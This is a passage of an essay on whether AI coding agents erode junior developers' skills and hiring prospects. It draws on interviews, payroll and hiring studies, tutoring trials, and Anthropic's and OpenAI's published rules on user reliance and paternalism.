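Other seniors also credited their judgement to years of mistakes. One said that people become senior by learning how work should not be done, and that juniors now see too few bad examples. A student independently complained that he had only seen good examples and didn't know what bad ones looked like.

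These memories can't show that routine work is necessary. Every senior in the study did it because there was no other way to start, and the researchers interviewed no one who had done the same work without developing good judgement. Another senior expected children who build things with AI from an early age to already be at a senior level when they start work, but nobody has yet been able to test that.

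The loss of practice can begin before a junior has a job. One student at first did his assignments without AI, but his classmates were getting nearly perfect scores with ChatGPT and his courses graded students against one another, so he "had no choice but to use it too". He later compared two courses in which he got the same grade. He felt that the one whose assignments AI could complete had mainly made him better at using ChatGPT, and that he had learned much more in the other. An employer reading his grades would not see that difference.

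His account fits the view that people are pushed into reliance, but not every student had given in completely. One still tried to avoid shortcuts but often took them when short of time, and another found room to think independently in projects he chose himself. A senior at a large enterprise said that juniors there do and learn much the same things as before, with AI added. Yu and Moon suspect that formal training protects juniors in large firms, but one senior's account is very little evidence. They recruited all 14 people through their own networks, so the study can't show how common these experiences are.

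### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

A junior can't learn on the job if nobody hires her. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used American payroll records on 3.5 to 5 million workers a month to compare occupations by how much of their work a language model could do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers in the exposed occupations were therefore 19% short of where they would have been if their employment had kept pace:

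1 − (0.89 / 1.10) = 0.19.

Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap. Firms were mostly hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The gap was 15% in July 2025 and has grown since. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they mainly use it to help with their own work.

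The table gives the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for 22- to 25-year-olds. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused this gap. Some of the differences between exposed and less exposed occupations predate ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. It also shrinks when they compare occupations that are similar in other respects.

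| What the comparison adjusts for | Gap in growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Working from home | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points |

Neither of the last two figures is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Adjusting for education may remove the effect of something else that happened to graduates. It may also remove part of AI's own effect, since AI may be best at the formal knowledge that degrees teach.

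Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that remote work is a more likely cause of the fall in juniors' share of new hires than AI. They studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Most occupations exposed to AI are also easy to do from home, and software development ranks near the top on both measures. When they examined each factor separately, both predicted a fall of around five percentage points in juniors' share of new hires, comparing occupations well above average on that factor with those well below. When they included both factors, the effect of remote work remained, while that of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

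Their explanation is that remote juniors are harder to supervise and learn more slowly, so firms have less reason to hire them. They cite Emanuel and colleagues, who found that engineers get 18.3% more feedback when they sit near their coworkers. The timing also fits this explanation. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) quotes the Harvard economist David Deming, who says junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out.

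Remote work isn't clearly a better explanation than AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for Lambert and Schindler's own measure of working from home, most of the gap they had found remained. The studies also differ in what they measure, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues count young people in work, while Lambert and Schindler look at the junior share of new hires. Lambert and Schindler's data end in 2025, and they don't rule out strong effects of AI on the labour market. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* combines the two explanations, arguing that remote work split junior jobs into routine tasks that were then easy to give to AI.

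Wage and unemployment data give little reason to blame AI alone for young workers' difficulties in the job market. Temple University (2026) reports that its economist Joshua Mask found lower pay for new workers in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI. OPB reports that a New York Fed analysis also found that AI did not explain the rise in unemployment among younger workers. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over the past three years for young people with and without degrees, although those without degrees are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. That suggests the job market is weak in general, which could still hide an additional effect of AI in occupations such as programming.

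Whichever explanation is right, fewer juniors now could mean fewer seniors later. In an invented example, a country has 100,000 senior developers, 5,000 of them leave each year, and half of all juniors eventually become seniors. Firms then need to hire 10,000 juniors a year to replace the seniors who leave. If they hire 8,000, only 4,000 will become seniors. If those juniors also learn less, so that only 40% become seniors, the number falls to 3,200. Five years of such hiring would eventually leave the country about 9,000 seniors short. That would matter little if AI had reduced the need for seniors by a tenth, but it would be serious if the growing amount of AI-written code had increased that need.

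No single firm has much reason to prevent the shortage. Lambert and Schindler cite an experiment by Pallais (2014) in which hiring inexperienced workers revealed information about their ability that helped them find other jobs, but the employer who took the risk didn't capture the benefit. Similarly, a firm that trains juniors pays for skills they can take elsewhere. The founder in South Korea can save money by hiring no juniors and hope to recruit seniors trained by other firms, but if most firms do the same, there will be few seniors to recruit. A graduate whom nobody hires never gets to choose between skill and convenience.

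### Writing, debugging and judging code

Recalling syntax, the exact words and punctuation of a programming language, is the clearest case of a skill losing value. The Brazilian juniors readily left it to AI, and a mistake usually shows up as soon as someone runs the code. Writing routine code from a clear description may be losing value too. IntuitionLabs (2026), citing *IEEE Spectrum*, reports that employment of American programmers fell by 27.5% between 2023 and 2025, while that of "software developers", whose work involves more design, fell by only 0.3%. Some of that difference could be due to employers giving the same people new job titles.

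The ability to judge code may be more valuable than before. Several of the Brazilian juniors said that writing code used to set a good candidate apart, but now anyone can produce it, and employers want people who can tell when the AI has ignored a business rule. A senior in the Korean study said that code now took little effort to generate but a lot to verify. Design skills could also become more valuable, because someone has to decide what all the generated code should do and how its parts should fit together.

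Debugging skill could matter less or more as AI improves. If agents fix nearly all bugs, developers will do less debugging, but the remaining bugs will be the hard ones, which may be expensive. A firm might then need one excellent debugger instead of ten competent ones. But people have normally learned to fix hard bugs by fixing easy ones, and the firm might have no easy bugs left for training.

Bastos and Ribeiro describe a similar difficulty with judgement, which they call the formative paradox. Employers increasingly want juniors to judge code, but people have mostly learned to do that by writing it. The debugging gap in the Trio trial gives this some support, but juniors may learn judgement in other ways. In 12 of the 13 Brazilian interviews, questions about how to write something had given way to questions about business rules and design. These juniors may be starting senior work earlier,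 but they may also have gaps in basic knowledge that their seniors no longer hear about.

We can't tell from the interviews which is happening. Nearly all the juniors said that AI makes people dependent, and nearly all denied becoming dependent themselves. They may also have overestimated how carefully they check AI's output.

### What would show that human checking no longer helps

When human reviewers find nothing wrong, that is weak evidence that they are unnecessary. Suppose people check 300 changes that an AI reviewer has already approved and find no faults. Even if they would have noticed every fault, about 1 in 100 such changes could still be faulty. They may also have missed faults because they were hurried or had never learned to recognise them.

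A randomised trial would be more convincing. A firm could have AI review every change and then choose half of them by chance for a further human review. For the next year, it would record faults that reached customers, along with decisions that nobody at the firm would have approved, such as a new voucher policy. Human review would be worth its time if

d × C > r,

where d is the reduction in the share of changes that cause a fault, C is the number of hours an average fault wastes, and r is the time a review takes. If a review takes half an hour and a fault wastes 100 hours (again, invented numbers), people would need to prevent a fault in at least one change in 200.

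If about 1% of changes caused faults in both groups, the firm would need roughly 3,000 changes in each group to rule out a benefit that large. A company the size of the one He and colleagues studied produces that many in less than a month. The firm would need a much larger trial to account for rare disasters, because a fault that wasted 100,000 hours would justify human review even if it occurred only once in 200,000 changes.

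OpenAI could test its agents similarly by randomly selecting some long tasks and barring researchers from intervening in them. If agents succeeded as often on those tasks as on the others, the interventions would have been unnecessary.

Both trials would have to use people who are good at the work. If the human reviewers were juniors who had always relied on AI, they might add nothing, even though a skilled developer would have found serious faults. The firm would also have to repeat the trial on different kinds of software, because people may still need to check the AI's work on a bank's payment system even if they don't need to check it on a web shop.

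## Whether people can keep both speed and skill

If developers will need some of their current skills for years, junior developers would do best with a tool that saves them time and still gives them practice. Researchers have built tools meant to do this and tested them on students. But such a tool helps only if people use it, and they can usually switch to a faster one easily.

### Hints instead of answers

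In autumn 2023, nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey took part in a randomised trial of AI help with mathematics. One group practised with GPT Base, a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. A second group used GPT Tutor, which gave hints instead of answers. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that GPT Tutor also included input from teachers. The third group had only textbooks and notes. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics. The students then took an exam without AI.

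*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared both AI groups with the unaided group. The study was published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025.

| Group | Practice score, compared with unaided students | Exam score, compared with unaided students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

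These are relative differences. To illustrate with invented scores, if the unaided students had averaged 40 points in practice and 60 in the exam, those with GPT Base would have averaged 59 in practice and 50 in the exam, and those with GPT Tutor 91 in practice and about 60 in the exam.

Bastani and colleagues concluded that students used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch". The safeguards in GPT Tutor prevented most of the harm. Students who used it got much better practice scores but not better exam scores, and they learned about as much as they would have from a textbook. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have greatly overestimated their learning.

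The trial can't show whether the hints or the teachers' input made the difference, because GPT Tutor had both. It also doesn't show that hints save time, because the sessions had a fixed length and students with AI got more answers right rather than finishing sooner. Junior developers want to finish sooner, and working through hints usually takes longer than pasting in a fix.

Seeing an answer doesn't always prevent learning. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a 2024 experiment with 274 people. Those who received mathematics help written by ChatGPT, including worked solutions, improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those without help. How people use an answer probably matters as much as whether they get one. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a 2026 study of disadvantaged students, similarly argues that the value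 of AI in education may depend less on the model than on the teaching and rules around it.

### A tutor that did worse than an ordinary chatbot

*AI Cosmos* (2026), a paper by a team at Tsinghua University, tested a learning system the team had built. The system gives a learner several AI agents with different roles, such as explainer and mentor, and a workspace for writing, running and debugging code. The researchers randomly assigned students to this system, an ordinary chatbot, or a chatbot instructed to act as an expert tutor. All three used the same language model, but only the ordinary chatbot could write complete solutions.

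The students, mostly first-year undergraduates, had two training sessions. In each, they solved one programming problem with their AI system, a second with help only if they needed it, and a third by themselves. They had to get all three fully right before moving on. A week later they took a test with two new problems.

| Group | Number of people | Average test score | Mastered both problems |
|---|---|---|---|
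| AI Cosmos | 19 | 68.0 | 36.8% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 17 | 61.5 | 17.6% |
| Chatbot acting as a tutor | 18 | 49.8 | 11.1% |

The differences in average score were not statistically significant (p = 0.20). To measure mastery, two experts judged, without knowing a student's group, whether the code substantially implemented the right method, since a program can pass some tests without doing so. By that standard, AI Cosmos users did significantly better than the group with the tutor, but not significantly better than the group with the ordinary chatbot. The percentages in the last column represent seven, three and two people.

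The team had an interest in the result, though it registered its plan in advance. The dropout rate is a bigger problem. Of the 140 students recruited, 100 took the first test and only 54 finished. Some of the others left because they already knew the material. If weaker students gave up more often in one group than in another, the averages could be misleading. The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether any of the students learned as much as they would have without it.

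Even so, the tutor's poor result suggests that withholding code may not be enough to teach programming. The ordinary chatbot's users may have done fairly well because all participants had to solve a third problem alone before they could continue. If so, a junior developer could get much of the benefit without a special tool by letting the agent fix one bug and then fixing the next similar one herself.

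The Tsinghua team also ran a trial on law questions with 111 students. Those who used AI Cosmos improved by 22.8 points, compared with 15.7 for users of an ordinary chatbot. A month later, the difference was no longer significant among the 54 students retested. The AI Cosmos group didn't find the work significantly more demanding, which is encouraging because people would be reluctant to use a tool that felt much harder, even if it taught them more.

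### Learning modes and who would use them

Existing products offer something similar. In July 2025, OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT, in which the chatbot responds with guiding questions, hints and short checks of understanding. Users can turn it off mid-conversation. A month later, Anthropic added two optional styles to its coding agent, Claude Code. In the explanatory style, the agent adds notes on why it wrote the code as it did. In the learning style, it also leaves marked gaps for the programmer to fill in.

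With the learning style, the agent might fix the voucher bug for the junior developer, leaving out only the few lines that handle a customer with two vouchers. To write them, she would have to decide the shop's policy herself or ask someone. But the agent would still have found the fault, so she would get little practice at debugging.

The Turkish trial gives some reason to hope that hint-giving modes do less harm than ordinary chatbots, but the least successful group in the Tsinghua trial also had a chatbot instructed to tutor. Neither trial tested study mode or Claude Code, and neither let people choose their tool.

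When people can choose, many take the quicker option. In the second fraction experiment by Liu and colleagues, most AI users mainly asked for answers, although they could have asked for hints. In the study by Balepur and colleagues, students preferred the agent to a chatbot that would not write their game. But about half of the programmers in the Trio trial asked for explanations or fixed their errors themselves without being told to. A mode that explains finished code is therefore likely to be more popular than one that withholds the code, though it may also teach less.

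A junior wouldn't need to use a learning mode for every bug. In the earlier example, she could save two hours on each of 100 bugs by using the agent, but expected to lose 300 hours by never learning to debug. If she fixes k of the bugs herself, her net gain in hours is

2 × (100 − k) − L(k),

where L(k) is the loss she still expects after practising on k bugs. If every bug she fixes lowers that loss by the same three hours, she should fix them all. But practice often teaches most at the start. If every 20 bugs halve the remaining loss (again, an invented figure), 40 bugs reduce it to 75 hours. She still saves 120 hours on the other 60 bugs, so she comes out 45 hours ahead. Delegating all 100 would leave her 100 hours worse off, and fixing them all by hand would save her no time. She can keep some of both speed and skill in this case, provided that she does the practice.

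### Keeping juniors close to seniors

An employer can make the practice part of the job. *AI-coding tools could be breaking the junior engineer pipeline* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how the University of Manchester's research software engineering department does this. The department takes undergraduates on year-long placements, and the current group already uses generative AI enthusiastically. Adrian Harwood, who runs the department, thinks trying to stop them would be futile.

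The department never asks a junior to do a project alone. Senior engineers review the juniors' pull requests, including code written with AI, and point out problems that a junior may not yet have the experience to see. Harwood says part of the job is now to teach juniors "how to police the tool", which means reviewing its output and understanding why some of it could cause trouble. He wants to train engineers rather than programmers, and he thinks engineers also have to understand what users need, turn that into a specification, check the result and work out what went wrong when it fails.

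If the junior at the online shop worked this way, she could still give the voucher bug to an agent. Her senior would ask her what happens to a customer with two vouchers, and she would have to find out before he approved the change. She would regain some of her comprehension, and people would again make the policy decision. She would regain less of her debugging practice, unless the senior sometimes asked her to find the cause before she opened the agent.

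Harwood is describing his own department, and he doesn't measure how much the juniors learn. His method also depends on seniors having time. If a senior spends half an hour discussing each of 100 repairs, protecting the junior's learning takes 50 hours of his time, compared with the 200 hours the agent saves her. That time is well spent if she stays and becomes a senior, but the shop gains little from it if she leaves after a year. Many firms seem to be moving toward less discussion of this kind. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes with a written comment from a human reviewer fell by nearly half as output grew.

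### What Anthropic and OpenAI say about reliance

Junior developers without such a senior depend more on how the tool behaves. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and use them in training.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that Claude should not encourage people to depend on it heavily when that doesn't truly serve them. The test is whether they "would endorse on reflection" how they rely on it. For example, a person who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. The case is different if they have said they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it is against their interest.

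Anthropic also wants Claude to consider more than the literal request. When the junior asks for help with the voucher bug, she wants the page to show the right total, and her larger goal is a shop that works. She probably also has preferences she wouldn't think to mention, such as keeping the code in the same programming language. She has a right to choose a fix that Claude thinks is second best. She also has a long-term interest in becoming a good developer, which Claude should take into account without being paternalistic.

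OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) aims to give users as much autonomy as is safe. To avoid paternalism, it makes as many of its rules as possible into defaults that users can override, sometimes implicitly. One of its examples of a question that needs a default is whether a model should explain its code in detail or simply deliver code that runs. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also commits OpenAI to optimising answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Benefit could include what a person learns, so the two companies' rules may lead to the same answer in many cases. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a further update to the spec in August 2026, mainly on other matters.

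These documents are statements of intent. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as described, and both earn money when people use the models more.

### Two people who want the same script

An office manager wants a script to rename 400 scanned invoices by date. A student who has told Claude she is learning to program asks for the same script.

By Anthropic's test, Claude should give the office manager the script, with a line on how to run it and perhaps a suggestion to try it on copies first. She would be unlikely to regret never having learned to write it, and a lesson on loops would waste her time. The student would probably not endorse getting the finished script, because she would learn little from it. Claude could instead ask her how she would find the date in one file name, let her try, and comment on her attempt. If finding the date requires a regular expression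 and she doesn't want to learn that notation yet, Claude can write that part, since she may endorse relying on Claude for some lines of the script but not others.

The junior developer is a harder case because she hasn't said whether she wants to learn. She wants the bug fixed before lunch, but she also hopes to become a senior developer. On reflection, she might approve of delegating any one of her 100 repairs but regret delegating all of them. The model usually has only the current request, and nearly all of her requests pass the test when considered individually.

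She could tell the agent in the morning to give her only hints. Suppose that later in the same conversation, an hour before a big sale, she asks for the finished fix. Under OpenAI's rules, a user's later instruction replaces an earlier one that conflicts with it, so she should get the fix. Anthropic's rules would let Claude remind her of her plan, but Claude should then respect her decision. Both responses are sensible on the day of a sale. But if she makes an exception every afternoon, neither company's rules would do much to keep her to her plan.

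The test also depends on what people know when they reflect. Developers who overestimate how much time an agent saves them, as those in METR's first trial did, may endorse a reliance they would otherwise reject. The test can't get people out of a collective trap either. Ana, who is competing with Ben for one job, would on reflection endorse using the agent as long as he uses it.

### Paternalism and the wish of the moment

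A company that decides what millions of adults would endorse is likely to be wrong about many of them. An office manager who asks for a script and gets a lesson instead has less control over how she spends her morning, even though the tool was meant to protect her autonomy. She may not know that the company chose this for her. Anthropic itself says that people often find paternalism and moralising disrespectful.

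Competition limits how much a company can restrict its users. OpenAI writes that businesses that build on its models and put overly restrictive rules on their users will be "less competitive in an open market". This pressure protects people from pointless restrictions, but it also discourages restrictions that would teach them something.

People can want things that conflict, so giving them whatever they ask for at each moment is not neutral either. The student wants to learn to program, but at eleven at night she wants the exercise to be over. If a tool always serves the second wish, it works against an aim she chose for herself. Anthropic similarly says that media and apps that compete for people's attention can satisfy them in the short term and harm them in the long term. A tool that holds back an answer because she asked it to is not paternalistic. The objection that it is paternalistic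 is strong only when the company puts its own idea of a good life in place of hers.

When people haven't said what they want, asking them is much less wasteful than guessing. Suppose 100 people ask for the invoice script and 20 of them would like to learn how to write it. If the tool withholds the code from everyone and the other 80 each lose half an hour, that wastes 40 hours. If it gives everyone the code, the 20 miss their practice. Asking all 100 a ten-second question would take about 17 minutes in total. The tool would have to remember the answer, because people asked every day will soon click whatever makes the question go away.

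Schools have more right to withhold answers than AI companies do, because students are there to learn and teachers are responsible for them. Employers are somewhere in between. The online shop pays for the junior's afternoon and has agreed to train her. Both AI companies let businesses that build tools on their models restrict what the models do for users, so the shop could set up its own agent to give juniors only hints on small bugs, say on two days a week. That would also help Ana and Ben, because neither could use the shop's agent to get ahead of the other on those days. The shop would have to accept that some bugs would take until the evening to fix.
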